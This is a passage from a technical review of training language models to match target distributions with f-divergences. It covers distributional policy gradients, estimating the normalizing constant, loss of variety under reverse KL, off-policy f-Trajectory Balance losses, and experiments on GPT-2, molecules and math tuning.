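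In Dymetman's small families, which have a separate softmax for each context, forward KL is convex in the parameters, so gradient descent with exact gradients can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A neural network lacks this guarantee because it shares parameters across contexts and trains on samples.

For large models, nobody has yet cleanly separated the effects of misspecification from those of the training path. Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 toward a target that it could represent, which rules out misspecification but leaves the path as a possible cause. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest, as future work, starting training with a small α and raising it gradually. If the final model is more varied than one trained with the large α throughout, the path matters. If the two are equally varied, the large α probably has a less varied optimum within the model family.

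### Is reverse KL to blame for lost variety?

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence, not the target. They argue that reverse KL is mode-seeking, so a policy of limited flexibility settles on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglects others. Their Lean experiments fit this account, since lower values of α generally gave more varied proofs and fewer correct single attempts. Several other papers attribute the loss to different causes or report results that seem to conflict with this account.

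GX-Chen and colleagues mainly study penalties for drifting from the base model. They first fitted a distribution with two peaks. With a single Gaussian, reverse KL settled on one peak and forward KL spread across both, as the usual account predicts. With a separate parameter for each outcome, both divergences recovered both peaks. They consider large language models flexible too, so they look for the cause of collapse in the target distribution. This is their main disagreement with Dymetman, who considers misspecification the normal case.

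Their explanation is strong when rewards are graded. If two texts are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the tilted target makes the higher-reward text e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have almost no variety, whichever divergence it was trained with.

I find the explanation less convincing for pass/fail rewards. In that case, the target keeps the base model's relative probabilities among correct answers. This explains why training adds no variety, but not why a trained model's correct answers are less varied than the base model's. Explaining that loss requires either a model family that can't represent the target or a training path that fails to reach it.

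GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that changes the target. It adjusts the rewards of all sufficiently good texts so that the target gives them equal probability, even if some were rare under the base model. This improved variety with either direction of the KL penalty. The result shows that the target matters, but not how divergences differ when the target stays fixed.

Sinha and colleagues blame the expected-reward objective itself. Their theorem describes how training proceeds under plain reward maximization, without an explicit target or a drift penalty. Their claim that it holds regardless of KL regularization is too strong, because a KL penalty lowers a text's advantage as the text becomes more common. The tilted target is therefore a stationary point for any β above zero, even if training approaches it slowly.

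The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. In its idealized form, this is the DPG update for a target proportional to the reward, so it minimizes a forward KL. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the standard algorithm GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four. This result is therefore evidence for fitting a target with forward KL, although the paper presents the remedy as a correction to reward maximization.

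Besides the bound for forward-KL penalties described earlier, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that a Jensen–Shannon drift penalty of fixed strength also cannot prevent collapse onto one strategy if the reward gap is large enough. In its experiments, runs with a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty eventually suffered the same sudden loss of accuracy as runs without one. These results are good reasons not to rely on a penalty to preserve strategies, but they do not apply to fitting a filtered target with forward KL, which has no β. In the two-strategy example, the best forward-KL policy uses B 40% of the time.

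Some studies of forgetting, which involve fitting a target, find that reverse KL preserves old behavior better. These findings seem to contradict the usual mass-covering account most directly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) represents old and new behavior as two peaks and trains a policy that starts on the old one. Forward KL forgot less when the policy could have only one peak, as the mass-covering account predicts, but reverse KL forgot less when the policy could have several.

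*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* offers an explanation for the second result. Suppose the model already represents both peaks correctly, the peaks do not overlap, and training adjusts only b, the old peak's share of the model's probability. Forward-KL training on new data alone minimizes log(1/(1 − b)), which is lowest at b = 0, so the old behavior disappears. The paper's reverse-KL objective has a target that includes the old peak, so it is lowest when b equals the old peak's share of that target.

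The two objectives therefore differ in their targets as well as their divergences. The paper's formulas show that forward KL to the mixed target is minimized at the same b as reverse KL. If 20% of the forward-KL training data comes from the old distribution, the best policy puts 20% of its probability on the old peak. A filtered target already includes every valid output the base model can produce, in the original proportions, so fitting it with forward KL does not create this pressure to forget.

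## Running the training and checking the fit

f-DPG training repeats one short loop. When all samples come from the current policy, each pass goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the policy π. If the task has prompts, draw several prompts and several texts for each.
2. Score each text. The policy gives log π(y), a frozen copy of the base model gives log a(y), and the verifier or reward model gives the weight that turns a(y) into the target score P(y).
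3. Update the estimate of Z with the new values of P(y)/π(y).
4. Compute w = P(y)/(Z · π(y)) for each text, and from it the pseudo-reward R(y) = −f′(1/w).
5. Subtract a baseline B from each pseudo-reward.
6. Move the parameters by η · (R(y) − B) · ∇log π(y), averaged over the batch.

Compared with REINFORCE, the main extra computation is running the base model in step 2. With a filtered target, the base model only has to run on texts that pass the check, because P(y) is zero for the rest.

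The texts in step 1 must be sampled from the policy's full distribution. Many systems generate text with top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, or with beam search, which looks for a single high-probability text. Both produce texts at frequencies that differ from the π(y) computed in step 2, so the ratios P(y)/π(y) would no longer average to Z.

### Each prompt has its own target

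*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extstended DPG to translation, summarization and code generation, where each prompt x has its own Zₓ. The extended method, conditional DPG, minimizes the forward KL averaged over prompts. Each batch contains 32 prompts with 32 texts per prompt, or 64 for code. The program estimates Zₓ from the texts for that prompt and adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

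Forward-KL training can ignore Z only when there is a single target. If the program divides by the same constant Z for every prompt, the average update for prompt x is Zₓ/Z times what it should be, so training minimizes an average of the divergences weighted by Zₓ. For a filtered target, Zₓ is the base model's pass rate, so a prompt that the base model gets right half the time counts fifty times as much as one it gets right 1% of the time.

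Korbak and colleagues ran this simplified version for comparison. In translation it did far worse than conditional DPG, and in summarization its divergence from the target began to rise again after about 500 epochs. In code generation the two methods performed similarly, especially when the only requirement was that the code compile. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to Zₓ varying less from prompt to prompt in the code tasks than in summarization, which fits the weighting argument.

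### Estimating Z from the policy's samples

Because P(y)/π(y) averages to Z throughout training, Go and colleagues keep a running average over all texts sampled since it began:

Z ← ( (N − 1) · Z + P(y)/π(y) ) / N

where N is the number of texts so far. At the start the policy is the base model, so for a filtered target P(y)/π(y) is 1 for valid texts and 0 for invalid ones, and the first estimates are simply pass rates.

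A running average helps less when each of thousands of prompts comes up only a few times. In their Lean experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems for roughly three epochs. Each time a problem came up, they made a new estimate of Zₓ using only the four proofs the policy had just generated.

Four samples give only a rough estimate of Z. In the four-text example with the filtered target, where Z = 0.2, the policy π = (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01) gives a ratio P/π of 0 for texts 1 and 2, 0.22 for text 3 and 5 for text 4. About 96% of groups of four samples contain no copy of text 4, and their estimates average 0.15. The other 4% average about 1.4. The estimate is therefore right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally about seven times too high.

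Using the same texts to estimate Z and to compute w also limits w. Within a group, the estimated values of w add up to the number of texts, so with four texts none can exceed 4. If exactly one of the four is valid, its w is 4 whether the policy produces that text too often or too rarely. On problems that the policy seldom solves, the update therefore differs from that of REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward only in size. The target's preferences among valid texts affect the update only when a group contains at least two different valid texts.

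### What an error in Z does

Suppose the estimate is c times the true Z. The program then uses w/c in place of w, with these consequences:

| Divergence | Pseudo-reward, up to a constant | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | w/c | scales the gradient by 1/c |
| α-divergence | c^(α−1) · w^(1−α)/(1−α) | scales the gradient by c^(α−1) |
| Reverse KL | log w | none |
| Total variation | ½ if w > c, −½ if w < c | moves the threshold from 1 to c |
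| Jensen–Shannon | log(c + w) | moves the bend in the curve from 1 to c |

With a single target, scaling the gradient by a constant has little effect on training. Adam, the optimizer that Go and colleagues used, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, which cancels most of the constant. With many prompts, the factor can differ between prompts, which changes how much each one contributes to the update. If Zₓ is ten times too large, that prompt's gradient shrinks by a factor of 10 under forward KL and 3.2 at α = 0.5, but by only 0.2% at α = 0.999.

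For total variation, a wrong estimate of Z can stop training too early. Suppose the estimate in the four-text example is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the policy has reached (0.25, 0.20, 0.40, 0.15). Both valid texts are still too rare, with w at 1.9 and 1.7. But doubling the estimate raises the threshold on w from 1 to 2, so all four texts get a pseudo-reward of −½. Subtracting the baseline makes these rewards zero, and the policy stays at a validity of 0.55. The error has moved the kink in the generator away from 1, so the target is no longer the only policy that minimizes the divergence.

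Jensen–Shannon is safer because its pseudo-reward still increases strictly with w when the estimate of Z is wrong. Training then minimizes a slightly different f-divergence whose only minimum is still the target. A large overestimate of Z makes the pseudo-reward nearly linear in w, as with forward KL, and a large underestimate makes it nearly logarithmic, as with reverse KL.

Two papers tested how much the estimate of Z matters in practice. Go and colleagues used a tilted target that rewards texts containing "amazing". If q is the fraction of the base model's texts that contain the word, Z is exactly 1 − q + q · exp(1/β). The running averages converged to this value under every divergence, and runs with estimated and true Z showed no significant difference. This is an easy case because there is only one target and the running average soon covers many thousands of texts.

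Kruszewski and colleagues compared their four-sample estimates with values computed before training from 128 base-model samples per problem, and found no clear advantage for the larger sample. Even 128 samples are few for a hard problem. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time, a set of 128 samples has about a 28% chance of containing no successes. Neither test covers total variation or Jensen–Shannon with many prompts, where I expect errors in Z to matter most.

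### Reducing the noise

For forward KL, Go and colleagues use the exact baseline, which is 1. For the other divergences, they subtract a moving average of past pseudo-rewards with weight 0.99, which covers roughly the last hundred updates. Kruszewski and colleagues use a leave-one-out average, which adapts to the difficulty of each prompt.

In an ablation by Go and colleagues, a baseline improved training for all divergences and helped reverse KL the most, probably because its pseudo-rewards can be large negative numbers. Without a baseline, such numbers lower the probability of any text in the batch, good or bad. In their 2022 comparison with reinforcement learning, Korbak and colleagues found that a baseline also lowered the variance of the forward-KL gradient, both when every text had to contain a particular word and when half the texts had to mention a woman.

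Larger batches also reduce noise. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023), in *disco*, trained GPT-2 with DPG to produce only texts containing "amazing". They varied the batch size from 128 to 4,096 and adjusted the number of steps so that every run used about four million samples. Runs with small batches produced the word fairly often, but their forward KL from the target was so large that it indicated a damaged model. With batches of 4,096, 57% of texts contained the word and the forward KL was 1.47 nats. By the identity behind GUARD, −log 0.57 = 0.56 nats of this come from the probability the model gives to texts without the word, and the other 0.91 from a mismatch between the model and the target among texts that contain it.

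But training with large batches can be slow. At a batch size of 2,048, Korbak and colleagues needed four million samples before half the texts contained "amazing", four times as many as at 256. This measures only how often the word appears, which the *disco* experiment shows is a poor guide to the fit. Large batches also don't remove the differences between divergences, since Go and colleagues still found that forward KL did worse than the others at 2,048.

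A third method is clipping, which caps the pseudo-reward. Kruszewski and colleagues drop the constant factor 1/(1−α) and use

min( w^(1−α) − 1, 10 )

The cap takes effect once w exceeds 11 at α = 0, 121 at α = 0.5, and 26 billion at α = 0.9.

In the four-text example, clipping at α = 0 reduces the pseudo-reward of text 4, which has w = 25, from 24 to 10, and the variance of the pseudo-reward falls from 6.07 to 1.29. In the idealized softmax policy, the expected change in text 4's parameter falls from 0.24 to 0.10, while text 3's rises from 0.06 to 0.16. Compared with the true forward-KL gradient, the update is biased against the rarest valid texts, which are often the reason for choosing forward KL. The bias doesn't move the optimum if the policy can represent the target, because the clipped pseudo-reward still rises strictly around w = 1. The clipped pseudo-reward corresponds to another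 f-divergence that puts less emphasis on texts the policy produces far too rarely.

Kruszewski and colleagues report that training was unstable without clipping for α of about 0.5 or less. This seems to conflict with their estimate of Zₓ, because if w can't exceed 4, a cap of 10 should never take effect. Perhaps the program computes w again after the policy has changed, or the sampling and training software assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The formulas in the paper aren't enough to determine the cause.

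They also never let the estimate of Zₓ fall below 0.0001, which prevents division by zero when no sample is valid. This minimum also shrinks w when the policy has made the sampled proofs thousands of times more likely than under the base model.

### When valid texts are rare

All these techniques need some valid texts. "Wikileaks", the rarest word that Go and colleagues used, appears in only one base-model text in 125,000. They trained for 5,000 epochs with a batch size of 258. Assuming one batch per epoch, an unchanged base model would produce about ten texts containing the word in the whole run.

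Until the first text containing "Wikileaks" appears, the estimate of Z is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. Choosing another divergence doesn't help, because at the start every usable pseudo-reward is a pass/fail reward times a constant, but that constant can be very large. With the correct Z, the first text containing the word gets a pseudo-reward of 125,000 under forward KL, 11 under Jensen–Shannon and ½ under total variation. The update also makes the about forty other tokens in that text more likely.

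Training on many prompts can make the problem easier because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. In Korbak and colleagues' translation task, the model had to write number words as digits, and only 0.6% of its translations did so at first. If all prompts were equally hard, about 82% of the groups of 32 translations would contain no valid translation. But a success on one sentence raises the chance of success on others, and the trained model followed the rule about 70% of the time. If training is still too slow, developers can draw the training texts from another model that produces valid ones more often.

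### What to measure

A high pass rate can hide a poor fit, so the papers track several quantities. Most are averages over texts sampled from the policy:

| Quantity | Average of |
|---|---|
| Forward KL to the target | w · log w |
| Reverse KL to the target | −log w |
| Total variation | ½ · abs(w − 1) |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2/(1 + w)) + w · log(2w/(1 + w)) |
| KL(π‖a), distance from the base model | log π(y) − log a(y) |
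| Validity, or average feature or reward | v(y), φ(y) or r(y) |
| Entropy | −log π(y) |

Estimating total variation requires no extra computation in forward-KL training. Korbak and colleagues point out that with a baseline of 1, the estimate is half the average absolute value of the numbers that multiply the gradient. Go and colleagues divide entropy by the number of tokens, because a policy that produces shorter texts would otherwise seem less varied. The formula for KL(π‖a) in the appendix on conditional DPG is missing its logarithm.

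For a filtered target, a perfect policy has a KL(π‖a) of log(1/A₁), which is 6.9 nats for a word that occurs once in a thousand texts, so a lower KL(π‖a) is not always better. It is more useful to compare KL(π‖a) with κ(m), the lowest value possible for a policy with the same validity m. In the four-text example, the policy (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01) has a validity of 0.7 and a KL(π‖a) of 0.74, while κ(0.7) is 0.58. The excess of 0.16 nats is the policy's reverse KL to the tilted target with the same validity, so it measures how far the policy has moved without gaining validity. Once KL(π‖a) and m are known, calculating the excess requires only the base model's pass rate.

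Self-BLEU and Distinct-n measure repetition in the wording. Self-BLEU compares each generated text with the others by counting the short word sequences they share, so a high score means that the texts resemble one another. Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences within a single text that are not repeats. A policy that always writes the same well-varied sentence would have a good Distinct-n and the worst possible Self-BLEU, so Distinct-n can't detect collapse. Go and colleagues also report perplexity under a separate language model, where lower perplexity indicates more fluent text. A collapsed policy can also have low perplexity if the texts it still produces are fluent.

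Finally, they track the standard deviation of the pseudo-rewards, which shows how noisy the updates are. Its scale depends on the divergence, so it is most useful for comparing stages of a single run.

### What the policy's own samples can miss

The divergence estimates all use only texts that the policy produces, so they leave out any text it has stopped producing.

In the four-text example, the true forward KL of the policy (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01) is 0.87 nats, most of it from text 4. But 37% of batches of 100 contain no copy of text 4. If the program estimates Z from the same batch, such a batch gives a forward KL of about 0.36, which is −log of the observed validity. The error grows as the policy becomes less likely to produce text 4. If that probability fell to one in a billion, the true forward KL would rise to about 4.9, while practically every batch would still give about 0.36.

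For a filtered target, developers can check for this by comparing the estimate of Z with its true value, the base model's pass rate, which they can measure separately. If the policy has lost text 4, the estimate is near 0.15 instead of 0.20, so the texts the policy still produces make up only about three quarters of the target. The estimate must use recent samples, because an average over the whole run includes texts from before the loss. It also needs enough samples, since small batches usually give a low estimate even when nothing is lost.

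If the base model's samples pass the filter often enough, they allow a more direct test. The samples that pass are draws from the filtered target, so averaging log a(y) − log A₁ − log π(y) over them estimates the forward KL without relying on the policy's samples. If the policy gives almost no probability to one of these texts, that text adds a very large term to the average.

### Signs of trouble

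| Problem | Where it tends to occur | Signs | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of variety | reverse KL | entropy falls early while the reward rises; the spread of pseudo-rewards jumps at the start | another divergence, a larger β |
| Very noisy updates | forward KL | a few pseudo-rewards far above the rest; the divergence stalls or rises | a baseline, larger batches, clipping |
| Noise close to the target | total variation | the spread stays near ½ although the fit is already good | smaller steps, Jensen–Shannon |
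| No signal | rare conditions, any divergence | all pseudo-rewards in a batch are equal; the estimate of Z stays at zero | samples from another model |
| Damage to the rest of the text | small batches | validity rises, and so does the divergence from the target | larger batches |
| Lost part of the target | any divergence | recent estimates of Z fall below the base model's pass rate | a more mass-covering divergence, an earlier checkpoint |

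An early fall in entropy can be temporary. When Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 toward a target it could represent, entropy under reverse KL dropped sharply and then recovered. The noise of total variation was clearest in a task where the base model was already close to the target.

### Available code

*disco* is an open-source Python library from Naver Labs Europe that works with Hugging Face Transformers models. The user loads a base model, defines features as Python functions, and lists the target average for each. The library then builds the target distribution, fitting the λᵢ if necessary, and trains a copy of the model with DPG or conditional DPG. During training, it logs an estimate of the forward KL to the target distribution.

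The library also includes quasi-rejection sampling, which improves the fit after training by accepting each text with probability min(1, P(y)/(k · π(y))). A larger constant k gives a better fit but rejects more texts. For the "amazing" model trained with batches of 4,096, Kruszewski and colleagues kept about 10% of the texts and reduced the divergence from 1.47 to 0.08 nats. The library did not include f-DPG when they released it in March 2023, but they planned to add it soon.

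Kruszewski and colleagues published their code for training with α-divergences in a GitHub repository called alpha-dpg. Their training scripts use verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. They describe the method as a drop-in replacement for GRPO because it estimates Zₓ from the proofs it already samples. They trained on four A100 GPUs and checked proofs in parallel on 28 CPUs.

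## Training on samples from another or older model

The training loop so far draws every text from the current policy. Large training systems often have some processors generate texts with a copy of the policy while others update the policy, so that neither task has to wait for the other. Fawkes and Hartford note that developers now tune many language models this way. By the time a text reaches training, the copy that generated it is several updates old, so the gradient formulas for samples from π no longer apply directly.

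Early DPG was deliberately off-policy, training on samples from a separate proposal model q. Parshakova and colleagues suspected that training on the policy's own samples converged poorly partly because the sampling distribution kept changing. They replaced q with the current policy only when the policy had a lower perplexity than q on a validation set. Controlled text generation usually has no validation set, because samples from the target are hard to get, so Khalifa and colleagues needed another rule for replacing the proposal.

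### KL-adaptive DPG

Importance sampling works with any proposal that can produce every text in the target's support:

−∇KL(p‖π) = E[ (p(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y) ], with y sampled from q

KL-adaptive DPG, the algorithm of Khalifa and colleagues, uses this formula as follows:

1. Set both the policy π and the proposal q to the base model.
2. Draw a set of texts from q. For each one, move the parameters by η · (P(y)/q(y)) · ∇log π(y).
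3. Average P(y)/q(y) over these texts to estimate Z, and add the result to a running average.
4. Use the same texts to estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q).
5. If the policy is closer to the target than the proposal is, copy the policy into q. Then return to step 2.

The estimates in step 4 come from the identity

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E[ (P(y)/q(y)) · log(P(y)/π(y)) ], with y sampled from q

and the same identity with q in place of π inside the logarithm. The two estimates share the term −log Z, so the policy replaces the proposal whenever the average of (P/q) · log(π/q) is positive. An error in Z can't change this decision. But the policy has just trained on the texts used in the test, which tilts the comparison slightly in its favor.

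Khalifa and colleagues compared this adaptive algorithm with a version that kept the base model as the proposal throughout. They trained GPT-2 to produce texts containing "US", "Paris" or "Vampire", which occur in roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 texts respectively. Over 10,000 updates with three random seeds per word, the adaptive version converged much faster, and the gap was larger for rarer words. Judging the proposal by total variation instead of forward KL made little difference.

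Neither measure exactly tracks the noise in the updates. In the four-text example, if the base model is the proposal and the policy is (0.2, 0.1, 0.69, 0.01), the policy's forward KL is 0.87 nats and the base model's is 1.61, so the policy becomes the new proposal. Text 4 then appears in 1% of samples instead of 5%, and its weight p/q rises from 5 to 25. The variance of the weights rises from 4.0 to 6.1, even though the new proposal is closer to the target by both measures.

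A separate proposal model also takes up memory, so Kruszewski and colleagues used clipping instead of keeping a second copy of the model.

### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

A simpler and very common method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers sample answers from the base model, discard those that fail the verifier, and train on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this method also minimizes the forward KL to the filtered target. With the base model as the proposal, the weight p/a is 1/A₁ for every valid text and 0 for every invalid one, so

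−∇KL(p‖π) = (1/A₁) · E[ v(y) · ∇log π(y) ], with y sampled from a

Apart from the factor 1/A₁, this is the supervised gradient on the texts that pass. With many prompts, keeping every passing answer weights each prompt by its pass rate, just as using a single Z for all prompts does. Keeping the same number of answers per prompt avoids this weighting.

Kruszewski and colleagues name two disadvantages of training on samples from the base model instead of using DPG. Most samples are wasted because the base model's pass rate stays low, whereas a DPG policy passes more often as it improves. The policy can also overfit because the pool of samples is finite.

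Khalifa and colleagues compared proposal distributions in a way that isolates the first disadvantage. For a filtered target, DPG with the base model as a fixed proposal is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with unlimited new samples, so overfitting can't explain why it was slow.

Another of their experiments shows the overfitting. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They used 500 of these for validation and trained on the rest. At the lowest validation loss, 56% of the model's texts contained the word. Further training raised both this share and the validation loss. The validation loss estimates the forward KL plus a constant, so by that measure the model at 56% was the best fit.

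DPG did not clearly do better on this word. In the *disco* experiment, the largest batches reached 57% validity after about four million samples. The two experiments were not matched, but they suggest that wasted samples are a serious problem only for conditions much rarer than this one.

One advantage of training on the base model's samples instead of the policy's own is that they can still include texts the policy has stopped producing. In the four-text example, text 4 makes up a quarter of the passing base-model samples throughout training.

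### A loss for samples from any model

For forward KL, switching to another proposal q is easy because π cancels out of the weight. Other divergences require multiplying the pseudo-reward by π(y)/q(y). This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small per-token differences compound. If the policy gives each of 500 tokens 1.01 times the probability that the proposal does, the ratio is about 145.

Fawkes and Hartford presented a way around these weights, f-Trajectory Balance, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Let Δ(y) = log π(y) − log p(y), which is negative for texts the policy produces too rarely and positive for texts it produces too often. The loss for one text is

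L_f(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [ f′(eᵗ) − f′(1) ] dt

Training lowers the average of this loss over texts sampled from a model μ, which can be the current policy, an older copy of it, or a different model. The loss has two useful properties.

**On-policy, its gradient is that of the f-divergence.** The derivative of L_f is f′(e^Δ) − f′(1), and e^Δ is π/p. Since p doesn't depend on the parameters,

∇L_f(Δ(y)) = [ f′(π(y)/p(y)) − f′(1) ] · ∇log π(y)

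When the texts are sampled from π, the constant f′(1) drops out of the average like any baseline, leaving the gradient of D_f(π‖p) from the on-policy theorem. Automatic differentiation therefore gives the correct gradient here, although it gives the wrong one for most direct estimates of a divergence.

**The minimum stays at the target off-policy.** The derivative of L_f is zero at Δ = 0, and its second derivative, e^Δ · f″(e^Δ), is never negative because f is convex. So L_f has its minimum value, zero, at Δ = 0, and the average loss over any μ is zero when π = p. If f is strictly convex, L_f has no other minimum, so the average is zero only if π(y) = p(y) for every text y that μ can produce. If these texts include the target's whole support, their probabilities under π sum to one, so π gives every other text zero probability.

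The support condition therefore requires that μ can produce every text that the target can. If μ produced only text 3, any policy with the right probability for text 3 would have zero loss, however it divided the remaining probability among the other texts. An old copy of the policy that gives a text a probability of one in a billion formally meets the condition, but in practice it will never produce that text during training.

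The second property also assumes that the policy can represent the target. If it can't, the best policy depends on μ as well as on f, because texts that μ frequently produces count for more. Off-policy training then no longer finds the member of the model family that is closest to the target in the chosen divergence.

### How the losses treat errors in each direction

For reverse KL, f(t) = t log t, so f′(eᵗ) = t + 1 and f′(1) = 1. The integrand is t, and the loss is Δ²/2.

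For forward KL, f(t) = −log t, so f′(eᵗ) = −e^(−t) and f′(1) = −1. The integrand is 1 − e^(−t), and the loss is Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1.

The table compares the losses for a text that the policy produces about 20 times too rarely (Δ = −3) and one that it produces about 20 times too often (Δ = 3). It includes two other members of the α-family that Fawkes and Hartford tested, the squared Hellinger distance and the Pearson χ² divergence.

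| Divergence | α | Loss L_f(Δ) | Δ = −3 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 | 16.1 | 2.05 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.5 | 2Δ + 4e^(−Δ/2) − 4 | 7.93 | 2.89 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | Δ²/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pearson χ² | 2 | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 2.05 | 16.1 |

Reverse KL gives both errors the same loss, while forward KL gives the underproduced text about eight times the loss of the overproduced text. The slopes, which set the size of the update, differ even more in magnitude under forward KL. They are −19.1 for the underproduced text and 0.95 for the overproduced text, compared with −3 and 3 under reverse KL.

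Fawkes and Hartford also prove a converse, that any smooth, strictly convex loss on Δ with its minimum at zero has the same on-policy gradient as some f-divergence. For the squared error, that divergence is reverse KL, so choosing this loss for its simplicity also means choosing reverse KL.

### Estimating the normalizing constant from a batch

Computing Δ requires Z, because Δ = D + log Z, where D(y) = log π(y) − log P(y). For each prompt, Fawkes and Hartford replace log Z with the number C that minimizes the average of L_f(D + C) over the sampled texts, and hold C fixed while differentiating. At this C, the slopes of the loss sum to zero over those texts, so C also serves as a baseline.

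For reverse KL, C is minus the average of D, and the loss is half the variance of D within the batch. For forward KL, C is the log of the average P/π, the same estimate that on-policy training uses. Total variation uses the median, and Jensen–Shannon requires a numerical search to find C.

With off-policy samples, C is generally not an estimate of log Z, but the loss is still minimized at π = p. If π = p, then D equals −log Z for every text, so C equals log Z and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero on every batch, D is constant, so π is proportional to P.

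This argument assumes that every text has a positive score, as it does under a tilted target. Under a filtered target, Δ is infinite for invalid texts, and so is the loss. A developer who knows Z can leave the invalid samples out, because matching p on all valid texts leaves no probability for invalid ones. This doesn't work with the batch estimate, because training then fits only the odds between valid texts, which the base model already has right. Training would therefore not make the model more likely to produce valid texts.

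### GFlowNets and the Kimi loss

The squared version of this loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. These models build an object such as a molecule step by step, and aim to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. A standard GFlowNet loss, trajectory balance, is the square of

log( Z · π(τ) / (R(x) · π_B(τ)) )

where τ is the sequence of steps that built object x, R(x) is its reward, and Z is a learned number. The backward policy π_B is needed because different sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule. A text has only one left-to-right order, so π_B is 1, and with P as the reward the expression reduces to Δ. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) brought this loss to language models whose samples come from older policies.

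According to Fawkes and Hartford, the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used a similar loss:

( r(y) − r̄ − β log( π(y)/π_old(y) ) )²

Here π_old is the model that generated the samples, and the average reward r̄ for the prompt replaces β log Z. This substitution is exact when π equals π_old and close when β is small.

The Kimi loss uses π_old in place of the base model, so the target in each round is the previous model tilted by exp(r/β), not a fixed distribution. If the policy reached its target in every round, then after n rounds it would be the base model tilted by exp(nr/β), as if β had been divided by n. Over many rounds, this approaches plain reward maximization.

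### Experiments on grids, molecules and images

Fawkes and Hartford first tested their losses on a 128-by-128 grid, where a model starts in one corner, moves step by step and chooses where to stop. Four small regions near the corners have rewards of about 2.5, and much of the grid has a reward of 0.001. Models trained with forward KL or Hellinger found all four regions, and did so sooner than models trained with reverse KL. Models trained with Pearson stayed in the first region they reached. On-policy runs showed a similar pattern.

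They then trained models to design molecules for three biological targets, with five seeds per setting. Training with α = 0.75 gave more varied molecules than reverse KL, while models trained with α = 1.2 collapsed onto a few high-reward molecules. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training worked best, producing a larger share of high-reward molecules than reverse KL in five of six comparisons.

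This resembles the test Kruszewski and colleagues proposed to separate the effect of the training path from that of the optimum. The runs that ended at α = 1.2 kept more variety than those that used it from the start, which suggests that the path matters. The runs that ended there may also have spent too little time at that value to collapse.

A third experiment tuned an image model to draw only odd or only even handwritten digits. When tuned for even digits with reverse KL, the model drew too many zeros and sixes. More mass-covering losses produced the digits in more equal proportions.

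### Asynchronous language-model tuning

The main test for language models used math questions from GSM8K and MATH. Fawkes and Hartford trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion. The samples came from a copy of the policy from 50 updates earlier. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 512 answers per step and 16 per question. They ran every setting with three seeds and used no clipping or importance weights.

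All the f-Trajectory Balance runs were stable. GRPO failed under the delay. Another standard algorithm, PPO, was unstable even in a version adapted for such delays, and its results were inconsistent across models. This is good evidence that the f-Trajectory Balance losses tolerate old samples.

Forward KL gave more diverse samples than reverse KL, with higher entropy but lower reward, and Pearson gave the opposite. The paper shows these results only as plots and does not state how much reward fell as entropy rose.

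We can learn less about the choice of divergence from this experiment than the run labels suggest, because Fawkes and Hartford changed the loss to handle a very small β. At β = 0.005, a correct answer's score contains the factor e²⁰⁰, which is too large for ordinary training arithmetic. They therefore used a tempered loss, L_f(βΔ)/β. For reverse KL this only rescales the loss, but for forward KL the slope becomes 1 − (π/p)^(−β), which is, up to scale, the slope for the α-divergence with α = 1 − β. Their β was 0.001, so the runs labeled forward KL had α = 0.999, and by the same calculation the Pearson runs had α = 1.001.

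With pass/fail rewards, the tempered losses differ mainly in how they weight questions. If a share s of the answers to a question is correct, an answer with reward r gets an update close to (r − s) times a factor that depends only on s. For reverse KL this factor is always 1. For forward KL it falls from 1.72 on the hardest questions to 0.63 on the easiest, and for Pearson it rises from 0.63 to 1.72. Rare and common correct answers to the same question get almost equal weight. A hundredfold fall in an answer's probability relative to the reference model has the same effect as adding 0.005 to its reward. The higher entropy under forward KL may therefore come from training less on questions the model already solves, rather than from protecting rare solutions.

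The entropy differences also appeared on competition mathematics and medical questions not used in training. But all the trained models scored very poorly on these questions, so we can't tell from these tests whether the extra variety helps a model solve more problems.

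## Experiments with four divergences on small language models

In February 2023, Go and colleagues posted the first broad comparison of f-divergences for fitting language models to explicit targets, which they presented at ICML later that year. They compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon (JS) on thirteen tasks. Most of the experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, to generate texts of at most 40 tokens.

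| Number of tasks | Base model | Target | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-2 | tilted | positive sentiment |
| 4 | GPT-2 | filtered | the text contains a given word |
| 4 | GPT-2 | tilted | the same four words |
| 1 | GPT-2 tuned on biographies | distributional | half about women, all related to science |
| 1 | GPT-2 | distributional | more favorable texts about Muslims |
| 1 | T5-small | filtered | summaries that name only people, places and organizations in the article |
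| 1 | GPT-Neo 125M | filtered | Python code that compiles |

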